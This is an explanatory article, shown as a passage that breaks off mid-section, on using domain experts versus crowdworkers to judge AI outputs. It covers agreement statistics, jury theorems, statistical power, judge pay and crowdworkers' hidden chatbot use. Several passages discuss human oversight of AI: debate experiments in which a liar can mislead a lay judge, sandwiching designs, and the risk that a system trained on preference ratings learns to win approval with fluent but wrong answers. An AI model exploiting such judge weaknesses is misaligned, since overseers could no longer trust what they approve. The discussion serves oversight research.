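# Domain experts and crowdworkers as judges of AI outputs

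## What judges are used for, and who is available to judge

Much of what we know about the quality of AI systems comes from people who read and judge their outputs. Some of these judges are domain experts, who are scarce and expensive. Others are crowdworkers, members of the public who do short paid tasks online. Crowdworkers are plentiful and cheap, but they miss errors that take training to see. A study's findings can depend on which kind of judge it used.

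Suppose a patient tells a chatbot that her lip has been numb since a dentist removed a wisdom tooth, describes what the dentist said about the X-ray beforehand, and asks whether this is malpractice. The chatbot replies fluently that numbness is a known complication, that she would have to show that the dentist's work fell below the accepted standard and caused the injury, and that she has three years to bring a claim. A reader without training can check that the answer addresses the question and does not contradict itself, and can use a search engine to confirm that such operations sometimes damage a nerve. A dental surgeon can judge whether the X-ray should have led the dentist to operate differently. A lawyer can judge whether three years is the right limit where the patient lives and when that period began, but neither specialist can judge the other's part of the answer. *AI Safety Needs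 Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) uses malpractice as an example of a question that may require detailed knowledge of both medicine and law, and notes that some questions involve more fields than any one person knows well.

### Terms

A judge is anyone who rates, compares or checks AI outputs, or decides which of two AI answers is right. A lay judge has no specialist knowledge of the output's subject. A crowdworker is someone a researcher recruits through an online platform and pays to do short tasks. Most crowdworkers are lay judges most of the time, but a crowdworker who is also a nurse knows a good deal about wound care.

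A domain expert has training or professional practice in the subject, but studies set different criteria. Prolific, a British platform that recruits people for online studies, admits someone as a "Domain Expert" after skills assessments, credential checks and an internal review. Irving and Askell would accept expertise in a hobby, a sport or local customs for some purposes. Readers therefore can't tell much from the word "expert" in a paper's abstract without looking up the criterion.

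To score judges, a study needs a reference judgement, such as an answer key or the verdict of an expert panel. If the reference is a panel's verdict, a lay judge's "accuracy" is agreement with that panel, and any mistake the panel makes lowers the scores of the judges who avoided it.

Inter-rater agreement is how far judges give the same verdict on the same items beyond what chance would produce. The simplest measure is Cohen's kappa:

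kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges each approve 80% of answers at random, they will agree on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they in fact agree on 84%, kappa is 0.16 / 0.32, or 0.5. Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation serve a similar purpose for graded scales and larger groups of judges. Agreement can be lower than expected on questions that look straightforward. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), two researchers rated the same survey answers, and alpha was .718 on whether a language model had written the answer but only .470 on how detailed it was. Judges can also agree on a wrong verdict. For example, two lay readers may both accept the three-year limit.

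Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. A comparison of two chatbots that uses only a few judges or questions has low power, so finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists.

### Three purposes

The right judge for the wisdom-tooth answer depends on what the person running the study wants to find out.

A study that aims to establish whether an answer is correct needs judges who can tell, or a trustworthy answer key. Lay judges are cheap but known to be less reliable for this purpose. They may still be worth using, but any disagreement with the reference judgement counts as their error.

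A developer who wants to know which of two replies patients prefer should ask patients, since the dental surgeon has no special standing on that question. (If the product is a research tool for law firms, the users are also the experts.) Prolific sells specialist verification and preference data separately, but a single rating often mixes the two. Irving and Askell point out that when people say which of two statements is "better", their answer depends partly on facts and partly on values. For example, "rain falls from clouds" and "many people dislike rain" are each better than their denials, but for different reasons. They also warn that a system trained on such ratings might learn no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best. A fluent, reassuring reply that gives the wrong deadline could win on preference and then influence how the next model is trained.

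Some experimenters choose lay judges for their lack of expertise. Developers expect to supervise AI systems that know more than any available person, and nobody can yet test that situation directly. A layperson judging a system's answers about dentistry is in roughly the position of a dentist judging a system that knows far more than dentists do. Experts take no part in such a study until the end, when they supply the reference judgements. Sandwiching experiments use this design, with a model whose ability lies between that of the participants and that of the experts who check them. Replacing the lay judges with specialists would make the verdicts more accurate but defeat the purpose of the study.

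### Irving and Askell's conflicting criteria

Irving and Askell wrote their paper at OpenAI to persuade social scientists to work on AI safety. Their proposed method was debate, in which two AI advisers argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides which one is telling the truth. AI systems can now argue usefully in natural language, but none could in 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the advisers as well. Experimenters could then test whether human judges are good enough before AI systems were able to debate.

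Five of their nine criteria for a good experimental task concern expertise. The experimenters must know the true answer independently of the debate, or they cannot score the judge. A false answer must be plausible, and the judge must not know the truth at the outset. The debaters must know more than the judge; otherwise one could simply ask the judge. There must be enough questions, judges and debaters for statistical significance, and more if the experimenters want to compare several forms of debate. Ideally, the task should also resemble the scientific, mathematical or ethical questions that people will want an AI's help with.

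Irving and Askell concede that their criteria for debate experiments "are conflicting". The first two amount to "not too hard" and "not too easy". It is also difficult to find questions that are both realistic and plentiful. Their toy game, in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, has an endless supply of questions with known answers, but it resembles nothing anyone would ask an AI. For a more realistic test, they suggested having two domain experts debate before a layperson, which makes almost every criterion hard to meet. The question needs an answer that the field agrees on but the judge can't look up. Both experts need the knowledge, and one also has to lie well, which Irving and Askell doubted most specialists outside law, politics and philosophy had learned to do. If the experimenters change the subject, they may have to find new debaters.

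Irving and Askell's informal trials show how much work a debate can take. One debate was about whether P and BPP, two classes of computational problem, are probably equal. The lay judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar, because the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. For a second debate, on how fast quantum computers can solve a standard logic problem, they let the lay judge interrupt with questions and capped the transcript at 3,000 words. They then showed it to several other people, asking them to spend no more than 15 to 20 minutes on it. Everyone identified the honest debater. An earlier attempt, in which the debaters could take back moves, had taken many hours. Irving and Askell said that the transcripts were illustrations and not data, and that even the quantum computing question had no proven answer.

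This is why large samples are so hard to collect for specialist tasks. The second trial used two people who understood quantum computation and one attentive layperson, and produced evidence on only one question. Showing the transcript to a hundred more readers would provide more evidence about how people read that transcript, but none about other questions. Irving and Askell thought the shortage of debaters might be solved with money, a broader idea of expertise that included football and cricket, or experiments entertaining enough to attract volunteers. They could not rule out that training an advanced system would eventually require thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions of short interactions.

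### The supply in 2026

For many years, researchers who needed lay judges quickly went to Amazon Mechanical Turk. Amazon launched the marketplace in 2005 to match people with small jobs such as labelling images or answering surveys, typically for a few cents each (The Next Web, *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, 2026). Amazon claimed in its documentation to have more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, but that count was not recent. It stopped accepting new customers on 30 July 2026 and, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026), closed the site permanently on 30 September. The closure also removed these workers from two other Amazon services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, through which companies ordered labelling and human review. Amazon gave no reason beyond an unspecified "assessment".

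Many academics had already left Mechanical Turk as Prolific and CloudResearch offered better quality controls, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. But much of the older evidence on lay judges came from Mechanical Turk's pool of workers, which no longer exists, so nobody can repeat those studies on the same population.

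The platforms that remain have moved towards specialists. Prolific's *The right expertise, when your project needs it* advertises more than 200,000 verified participants, including over 20,000 healthcare professionals in 42 countries whose licences the company checks against official registers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that experts now make up 30% of Prolific's participants. Other firms deal mainly in skilled labour, including Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1, all named in Bianet's *Humans in the machine*. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor alone hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, puts demand from AI laboratories at three to four times what Mercor can supply, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna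 AI*, a Swedish survey of the trade. Foody has an interest in reporting high demand, but the pay rates on offer also suggest that demand exceeds supply.

| Judges | US dollars an hour | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General participants on Prolific | 8 minimum, 12 recommended | Platform's rule and advice | Prolific |
| Language specialists on Prolific | from 30 | Platform's advice | Prolific |
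| Science and programming experts on Prolific | from 50 | Platform's advice | Prolific |
| Healthcare professionals and senior experts on Prolific | from 100 | Platform's advice | Prolific |
| Lawyers at Mercor | 60–150 | Advertised | Dagens PS |
| Doctors at Mercor | 110–250 | Advertised | Dagens PS |
| Condensed matter physicists | 170 | Advertised by recruiters | PYMNTS |
| Civil rights attorneys | up to 400 | Advertised by recruiters | PYMNTS |

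A million judgements of five minutes each, the low end of what Irving and Askell imagined, would take about 83,000 hours. Pay would total $1 million at $12 an hour, or over $8 million at $100 an hour for specialists, on the generous assumption that they need only five minutes per judgement.

Advertised rates vary widely and may not match what workers earn. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a running count by the job board AITraining.jobs, found on 4 December 2026 that median advertised pay for work in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. A freelance communications specialist told Bianet that her client cut the time allowed for each task and that she got no pay for assignments that ran over. Such limits may also affect the data, since an expert without time to check an answer may do little better than a layperson. Low pay may also limit which lay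 workers take part. Prolific cites research by Aksoy and Nevo (2025) which suggests that studies of up to 15 minutes need to pay roughly $12.50 an hour, well above the platform's own minimum, to avoid drawing from a narrow slice of the pool.

### Crowdworkers who use language models

All this assumes that the person who accepts the task also does the judging. In 2023 Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33 to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model on a text-summarising task. Later estimates vary by platform and detection method.

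Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey, on privacy and drones, on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They logged keystrokes and flagged anyone who copied a passage of the survey and pasted in outside text, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted to using AI. They flagged 8% of the 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk. The samples are small and they had no independent way to confirm who had used a model, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% still seemed to be using a model, and 29.4% gave junk answers.

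A larger sample supports Prolific's figure. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, published in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*, examined keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025. About 9% gave answers consistent with AI help or some other outsourcing, despite measures to deter it. Self-reported use is higher. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, nearly a third of some 800 Prolific users told researchers they had used AI tools in at least some survey work, though the question covered their whole history on the platform, not one study. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, reports detection rates of 1% or less outside Mechanical Turk in a test of 5,200 participants on ten platforms. His company sells the product under test, and his figure covers AI agents that complete a survey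 by themselves, not people who paste from a chatbot.

Some specialists also use AI to critique AI. Mercor makes contractors install time-tracking software partly because the company has caught some of them doing this, a spokeswoman told Mint.

These studies looked for model use in written text, so it is uncertain how far their findings apply to judging. A judge who clicks on the better of two answers has no text to paste, and a keystroke log will show nothing unusual. In Xu and Malkin's study, 67.4% of suspected model users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of everyone else, although all the chatbots the researchers tried got it right. Perhaps the suspected users relied on a model for the writing and clicked carelessly through the rest. In the larger Prolific study, flagged participants outperformed the honest ones by up to 1.5 standard deviations,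 so a filter that discards poor performers would have kept them.

If a judge has a chatbot supply the verdict, the damage depends on the study's purpose. A preference study would report the chatbot's choices as patients' preferences. In a study of correctness, a chatbot might well make a lay judge more accurate, but it may miss the same errors as the system it is checking, and judges who consult similar models will tend to make the same mistakes. Adding judges does not remove these shared errors, which many judges make on the same item for the same reason. Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI-written answers were more similar in meaning to one another than the remaining answers were, with an average similarity of 0.535 against 0.347. Cheating also reduces statistical power. Simulations in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* suggest that undetected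 cheating at the 9% level can shrink observed effects by 10% and raise the sample a study needs by up to 30%.

Secret chatbot use is an odder problem for experiments on oversight, because they depend on the judge being uninformed. A participant who secretly asks a second chatbot about the X-ray is no longer the uninformed overseer the experimenter meant to study. Experimenters can openly give every participant the same assistant and measure what it adds, but if participants get help that nobody recorded, experimenters can't tell whose judgement they measured.

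## How judge accuracy and the number of judges trade off

At the rates in the previous section, one hour of a healthcare professional's time on Prolific costs about as much as eight hours from general participants. Which is the better buy depends on how often each kind of judge is wrong, whether the lay judges are wrong about the same items, and whether the study needs the right verdict on every item or only a comparison between two systems. A researcher can work this out with simple arithmetic after making some assumptions about how judges err, and studies going back to 2008 give some indication of how well those assumptions hold.

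### Majority votes

Suppose every item in a study is a question with two possible answers, and a lay judge picks the right one 60% of the time. A researcher shows each item to 25 such judges and takes the majority verdict. If the judges err independently of one another, the majority is right whenever at least 13 of them are, and the binomial distribution gives the probability:

P(majority right) = Σ C(25, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(25 − k), for k from 13 to 25, ≈ 0.85

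Here C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 25. So 25 people who are each only slightly more accurate than a coin toss are together about as accurate as one expert who is right 85% of the time. With 101 such people, the group's accuracy is 98%.

This is an instance of the oldest jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it applies to majority votes between two options. It assumes competence, meaning each voter is right more than half the time, and independence, meaning one voter's mistakes don't help predict another's. If both assumptions hold, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

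Judges who all read the same text are unlikely to make independent errors. If one lay reader accepts the three-year limit in the wisdom-tooth answer because it sounds precise, the next 200 probably will too. A small change to the calculation shows how much such shared errors reduce the benefit of adding judges.

Suppose 80% of the items are ordinary, and lay judges are right on these 70% of the time. The other 20% are misleading, and lay judges are right on these only 30% of the time. The judges still vote independently on any given item. A single lay judge is now right on 62% of all items (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), slightly better than before.

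| Lay judges per item | Majority right, ordinary items | Majority right, misleading items | Right overall | Overall, if accuracy were 62% on every item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 62% | 62% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% | 70% | 72% |
| 25 | 98% | 2% | 79% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 80% | 100% |

A crowd of any size is at most 80% accurate, so one expert with 85% accuracy does better than any crowd. Adding judges makes verdicts on misleading items less accurate, because a larger crowd more reliably chooses the answer most people believe, which is wrong on those items.

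The votes themselves give no warning of this. On an ordinary item about 70% of votes go to the right answer, and on a misleading one about 70% go to the wrong answer, so both kinds of item produce the same margins. If the researcher could tell them apart, the best plan would be to leave the ordinary items to the crowd, which beats the expert there by 98% to 85%, and to send the expert the rest. (A later section covers designs that try something like this, or that use a few expert labels to correct the lay ones.)

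Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) argue that the theorem wrongly concludes that large crowds are infallible because of its independence premise. They prove a revised theorem, under premises they consider defensible, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. Those premises must exclude some cases that could easily arise in a study of AI outputs. Suppose lay judges are right 95% of the time on 70% of items, and 40% of the time on the other 30%, which are slightly misleading. One judge is right on 78.5% of items, and a majority vote of three judges is right on 80%. Adding more judges then lowers accuracy, to about 75% with 25 judges and towards 70% as the crowd grows.

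### How many lay labels match one expert

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, measured how many lay judgements it takes to equal an expert's. They took items from five language tasks that experts had already labelled and had ten Mechanical Turk workers relabel each one. They considered all five tasks "natural and learnable for non-experts".

Snow and colleagues had workers rate 100 news headlines from 0 to 100 for each of six emotions, and also rate how positive or negative each headline was. They scored each judge by the correlation between that judge's ratings and those of the experts. Averaged over the six emotions, the correlation was 0.576 for one expert, compared with the other experts, and 0.417 for one worker. They then averaged the workers' ratings in groups of every size up to ten to find the smallest group that matched a single expert. Two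 workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but it took five for the positive-or-negative scale, seven for joy and nine for surprise. Ten workers fell slightly short for fear (0.689, against the expert's 0.711). On average across the seven scales, four workers matched one expert.

This study shows that four lay judges can replace one expert on a task that lay people can already do. The number four depends on the task. Deciding whether a headline is sad takes no training, so the experts had only a small advantage to begin with. The study also compared the average of several lay people's ratings with a single expert's raw ratings. Averaging reduces the effect of each individual's quirks, and it would have improved the experts' ratings in the same way.

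The other tasks gave similar results. The majority vote of ten workers matched the answer key 89.7% of the time on whether one sentence follows from another, while experts had agreed with one another on 91% of one part of the dataset and 96% of another. The majority matched the key 94% of the time on which of two events in a news story happened first. A third task asked whether "president" in a passage meant the head of a company, the head of the United States or the head of another country. The crowd differed from the key on only one of 177 passages. That passage began "The Egyptian president said he would visit Libya today", and the key labeled him as the head of a company. Nine of the ten workers correctly disagreed. A crowd can therefore correct an expert's slip when most of the workers don't make the same mistake.

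A quick way to look for shared errors is to compare lay judges' agreement with an expert to their agreement with one another. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) did this for crowdworkers who labelled hate speech on TikTok. An independent domain expert relabelled 120 of the items without seeing the crowd's labels. The average kappa was 0.65 between the expert and individual crowdworkers, and 0.47 between crowdworkers. The paper uses this to justify combining the crowd's labels by majority vote.

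That ordering is weak evidence on its own, because it can also appear when lay judges share errors. In the example with misleading items, an infallible expert would agree with a lay judge on 62% of items and two lay judges would agree with each other on only 58%, yet a large crowd gets a fifth of the items wrong. The size of the gap is more informative. If the two labels are equally common, the expert is always right and lay errors are independent, the crowd's internal kappa should equal the square of its kappa with the expert. That square is 0.42 for the TikTok data, close to the observed 0.47, but 0.06 for the misleading-item example, where the actual figure is 0.16. So the hate-speech labels look fairly free of shared error, though this rests on one expert and 120 items.

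### Comparing two systems

Many studies are done to find out which of two systems gives the better answer more often. For that purpose, judges can be wrong on many items, as long as their mistakes favor each system equally often.

Call the systems A and B, and let B's answer be truly better on a share 0.5 + d of the items. Assume that a judge recognises the better answer with probability p, whichever system produced it. The judge then chooses B correctly on some of the items where B is better, and by mistake on some where A is:

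observed share for B = p(0.5 + d) + (1 − p)(0.5 − d) = 0.5 + (2p − 1)d

If judges are right with probability p, their mistakes multiply the gap between two systems' win rates by 2p − 1. An expert who is right 90% of the time turns a true 60–40 split into 58–42. A lay judge who is right 60% of the time turns it into 52–48, which is much harder to distinguish from a tie.

For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of judgements needed is roughly

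n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / [(2p − 1)d]²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 comes from the power, and 0.25 is the variance of a verdict that is almost equally likely to go either way. The formula assumes that each judgement comes from a different judge and concerns a different item. Because the shrinking factor, 2p − 1, is squared, the required sample grows as 1/(2p − 1)². The table gives the results for d = 0.1.

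| Judge's accuracy (p) | Observed split | Judgements needed | Break-even price of one judgement by a 90% accurate expert, in lay judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60–40 | 196 | – |
| 0.9 | 58–42 | 306 | – |
| 0.8 | 56–44 | 544 | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | 54–46 | 1,225 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 52–48 | 4,900 | 16 |

The last column is the ratio of the two sample sizes. With lay judges at 0.6 accuracy and experts at 0.9, the ratio is (0.8 / 0.2)² = 16, so experts are cheaper if one of their judgements costs less than 16 lay judgements. If each judgement takes five minutes, a lay judgement at $12 an hour costs $1, and the lay study costs $4,900. At $100 an hour, the 306 expert judgements cost $2,550. The two designs cost the same when experts earn $192 an hour, which is within the range Mercor advertises for doctors.

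This result depends heavily on lay accuracy. If lay accuracy is 0.7 instead of 0.6, the break-even ratio drops from 16 to 4, and general participants become cheaper than a $100-an-hour professional. A researcher who can only guess at lay accuracy therefore can't tell which design is cheaper. A pilot on items with known answers would be a better guide than any general rule about crowds.

The formula also shows that majority voting is an inefficient way to compare systems when new items are easy to get. Three votes on the same item raise a lay judge's accuracy from 0.6 to 0.648. The majority verdict is then worth only about 2.2 single judgements, and a verdict from 25 votes is worth only 12. Spreading the votes over more items gives a better comparison, even though each verdict is less reliable. Repeated votes are useful when each verdict has to be reliable, as in an answer key, or when items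 are scarce.

### When errors favour one system

Everything in the table depends on errors being equally likely whichever system gave the better answer. This may not hold if one system writes more fluently. Suppose B is better on 60% of items, but A sounds more authoritative, so lay judges recognise A's better answers 80% of the time and B's only 50% of the time. The judges are right on 62% of items (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8), yet they prefer B on only 38% (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2), so the worse system appears to win by 24 points. A larger sample only makes this wrong conclusion more statistically significant, and fewer than 140 judgements would give 80% power to reach it.

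A researcher can't tell from a lay judge's average accuracy whether a comparison is reliable, because that depends on where the errors fall. One of the few large tests of this comes from research on web search. For *Crowd vs. Expert* (2018), Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues took 50 search topics and about 100 documents per topic from a 2014 competition between search systems, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's assessors had already judged which documents were relevant. They were experts in judging relevance, but not necessarily in the topics. Kutlu and colleagues collected five judgements per document on Mechanical Turk at five cents each, about 25,000 in all, and asked workers to copy out the sentences that supported their verdict.

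The majority of five workers agreed with NIST on only 79.9% of documents, but this hardly affected the ranking of the competing systems. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.937 between the crowd's ranking and the official one. Researchers treat 0.9 as good enough, and NIST's own judgements on the same sample of documents gave 0.905. Kutlu and colleagues then introduced random errors into 20% of NIST's verdicts and ranked the systems again. The new rankings had an average tau of 0.882 with the ranking from the uncorrupted verdicts, compared with 0.947 for the crowd's ranking. The crowd's disagreements had apparently fallen on documents that made little difference to the ranking. Errors can therefore do less harm than random ones, as well as more harm, as in the example above.

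Two of the researchers examined 200 documents on which the crowd's majority had differed from NIST, and sided with NIST on only 51.5%. They attributed 21.5% to mistakes by the NIST assessors, 20% to matters of judgement, such as how relevant a document must be to count, and the rest to other causes. The figure of 79.9% therefore understates how often the crowd was right. Weighting the workers by their estimated reliability did not raise the figure (79.8%), which suggests that a few careless workers were not the main source of disagreement.

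The order of the tasks mattered more. In a separate trial with 370 documents, the majority's accuracy was 67.3% when workers switched between topics and 78.1% when they finished one topic before starting the next. If these were verdicts in a comparison of two systems, the 1/(2p − 1)² rule implies that grouping tasks by topic would cut the number of verdicts needed by a factor of about 2.6, at no extra cost.

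Kutlu and colleagues used general-knowledge topics and limit their conclusion to topics of that kind. They cite earlier work by Kinney and colleagues, who found that non-experts judging specialist queries made errors large enough to distort the evaluation of search systems. They also cite Clough and colleagues, whose crowdworkers ranked systems correctly in a specialist field but were worse than experts at telling highly accurate results apart. The second finding is more worrying for current AI systems, because the outputs researchers now want to compare are often all good.

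### A few judges with many items each

The sample sizes above are based on each judgement coming from a different person, which is rare in studies with experts. A team that needs 305 expert judgements is more likely to recruit five specialists and give each 61 items.

Verdicts from the same person resemble one another. One specialist may prefer short answers throughout, and another may dislike B's habit of hedging. The within-judge correlation, r, measures this resemblance. It is 0 if a judge's verdicts are no more alike than verdicts from different people, and 1 if each judge always votes for the same system. If each judge gives m verdicts, the sample carries only as much information as

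effective sample = number of judgements / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Even a small r matters when m is large. If r = 0.05, judges' personal rates of choosing B vary around the average with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. For the five specialists, the divisor is 1 + 60 × 0.05 = 4, so their 305 judgements count as about 76, and the study's power drops from 80% to about 28%. For 490 lay judges who do ten items each, the divisor is 1.45, so their 4,900 judgements count as about 3,380, and power drops from 80% to about 64%. After the correction, the lay study is more than twice as likely as the specialist study to detect the difference.

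Giving the five specialists more items won't fix this. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of judges divided by r, which here is 5 / 0.05 = 100. Even with a million items each, the study would have only about 36% power, and less under a test that properly allowed for having just five judges. Power stays low because five judges are too few for their personal habits to average out well. If personal rates vary by 11 points, the average of five judges will typically miss the average for the whole profession by about 5 points, and the study is looking for a difference of 8. More items would measure these five judges' habits more precisely without adding information about other specialists.

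Whether this matters depends on the claim. A hospital that wants to know which system its own five-member committee prefers needs only more items, because no other judges are relevant. Supporting the claim that "doctors prefer B" requires more doctors, because the claim is about doctors in general. The table shows the cheapest ways to reach an effective sample of 306 with experts who are right 90% of the time, again with r = 0.05.

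| Experts | Items each | Total judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 306 | 1 | 306 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 |
| 50 | 9 | 450 |
| 30 | 20 | 600 |
| 20 | 62 | 1,240 |
| 16 | 415 | 6,640 |
| 15 or fewer | Impossible | – |

Thirty experts with 20 items each look like a reasonable compromise. At $100 an hour and five minutes per item, they would cost $5,000. Lay judges who are right 60% of the time and do ten items each would need about 7,100 judgements from 711 people, costing about $7,100. The experts are still cheaper, but the break-even price ratio falls from 16 to about 12 because each expert does more items than each lay judge. If both groups did the same number of items per person and had the same r, the correction would cancel out and the ratio would stay at 16. These sums leave out the cost of finding and vetting 30 specialists, which may be why the team stopped at five.

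### Underpowered studies of language systems

Published studies have often been smaller than any of these designs. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined 41 papers from a major language-technology conference in 2019 that asked people to rate the output of a new system and its best rival, and found 117 comparisons. In 69% of the experiments people rated 100 items or fewer, and the most common design had three workers. For over a third of the experiments, the papers didn't report how many ratings each item received, and for 28% they didn't report the total number of workers.

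Card and colleagues then simulated experiments of various sizes. They took realistic values for the variation between items and between workers from several large datasets, because a simulation that treats all workers as identical can overestimate power. In the more typical, high-variance setting, three workers and 100 items gave adequate power only if the systems differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. That equals 0.8 points on a five-point scale, a far larger gap than most new systems achieve over their rivals. In the low-variance setting, detecting a difference of 0.05 still required at least ten ratings on each of 100 items. These results are consistent with the formula for few judges, by which 300 ratings from three people count as about 50 when r = 0.05.

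Low power can exaggerate differences as well as hide real ones. In a small study, only an unusually large observed difference can reach statistical significance, so published significant results tend to be exaggerated, and some point in the wrong direction. Card and colleagues give the example of a population in which 65% of people prefer one dialogue system. A sample of 100 people has over 80% power, and its significant results overstate the 65% only slightly, whereas a sample of 25 has about 30% power and its significant results overstate it badly.

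These figures are now dated, but better systems have made the problem harder. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, points out that high-quality models may differ less often or more subtly, so detecting the difference takes more judgements. Under the formula for comparing two systems, narrowing the true split from 60–40 to 55–45 halves d and quadruples the required sample, to about 1,225 judgements from the 90% accurate experts or 19,600 from the 60% accurate lay judges.

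### More items or more raters

A team with money for 1,000 judgements could buy one judgement on each of 1,000 items or 20 on each of 50. By the arithmetic above, the first plan is better for comparing two systems. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a supporting result by Dorner and Hardt that, under certain assumptions about binary comparisons, a large enough budget is better spent on new items than on relabelling old ones.

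In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) argue that it is often better to collect more ratings on fewer items. They fitted statistical models to existing collections of human ratings, such as one in which five people rated each tweet for offensiveness, and used the models to generate as many artificial ratings as they needed. They also simulated two AI models, one that responded just as the human raters did and one that was slightly off, and checked how reliably a test could identify the better one. For many common measures, five to ten responses per item were not enough. With a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item sometimes gave more reliable results than spreading the responses over more items.

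The two positions mostly concern different targets. If each item has one right answer, more votes on it only remove noise, and a new item usually adds more. Homan and colleagues treat offensiveness as a matter of opinion, so the correct answer is the whole spread of human responses, and one rating reveals almost nothing about that spread. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to categorical ratings and found that the best split between items and raters depends on the measure. For every dataset, 1,000 judgements or fewer were enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a post about the paper, recommends more items for matching the majority verdict and more raters for capturing the range of opinion.

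The majority-verdict case is usually the relevant one when choosing between experts and crowdworkers. If an AI output gives three years as the time limit for a malpractice claim, that is either right or wrong, and 20 lay judgments of it would mainly record an error the judges share.

All of this work treated the responses to each item as an anonymous sample, as though nobody had rated more than one item, but most raters rate many. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) uses datasets that record who gave each rating. One of them, DICES, contains 350 chatbot conversations, and the same 123 people rated every one for safety. Another contains over 107,000 social media comments, which raters judged for toxicity in batches of 20. The researchers repeatedly drew simulated studies from these data, sometimes tracking raters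 across items and sometimes ignoring their identities, and made one simulated AI model worse by randomly changing 30% of its responses.

Ignoring which rater gave each judgement made the evidence look stronger than it was. With 5,000 judgements from DICES, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation ignored raters' identities and 0.045 when it tracked them. When the simulation changed only 20% of the responses, 25,000 judgements seemed to be enough if raters were ignored, but even 50,000 were too few once they were taken into account. On the toxicity data, keeping the batches and their raters together raised the smallest sufficient number of judgements from 500 to 2,500 for some measures, including accuracy, and from 500 to 1,000 for others. The best split between items and raters was also less consistent than Korn and Welty's advice suggests. For accuracy, the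 successful design with the fewest judgements used one rater per item on the toxicity data and 40 on DICES.

These increases offer a check on the value of 0.05 for r. With batches of 20, the divisor is 1 + 19r, so a doubled budget corresponds to an r of about 0.05 and a fivefold increase to about 0.2. The comparison is rough because Pandita and colleagues tried only a handful of budget sizes and their measures differ from a simple preference share, but it suggests that 0.05 is at the low end. At r = 0.2, the five specialists' 305 judgements would count as only 23 independent ones, with power of about 12%, and the 490 lay judges would have power of about 39%, which is too low for either study to be worth running in that form.

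Ordinary people hold strong and differing views on toxicity and chatbot safety, so r may be lower for specialists who apply a common professional standard. It may instead be higher if specialists belong to rival schools or differ in how strict they are, and a later section covers how much they disagree. Researchers could estimate r from their own data if they recorded which judge gave each verdict, but public datasets often leave out rater identifiers. Without them, a reader can't tell whether 300 expert judgements carry as much information as 300 independent judgements or as few as 23.

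## Writing and translation: when expert and lay judges reach opposite verdicts

Expert and lay judges have leaned in opposite directions on AI-written fiction, so the assumption behind the previous section's calculations, that a lay judge is a less accurate expert, doesn't fit here. Adding judges to either group only makes that group's answer firmer, and it isn't obvious that the lay answer is the wrong one.

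### The same excerpts, two groups of readers

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) showed expert and lay judges the same pairs of excerpts. The experts were 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes, and nearly all held or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the highest degree in the field.

These writers first wrote the human excerpts, at $75 each. Each excerpt ran to at most 450 words and imitated one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang or Margaret Atwood. The writers worked from 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of the scene. Three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions, which produced 150 pairs, each with one human and one AI excerpt. For another 90 pairs, the researchers fine-tuned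 (further trained) a separate version of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

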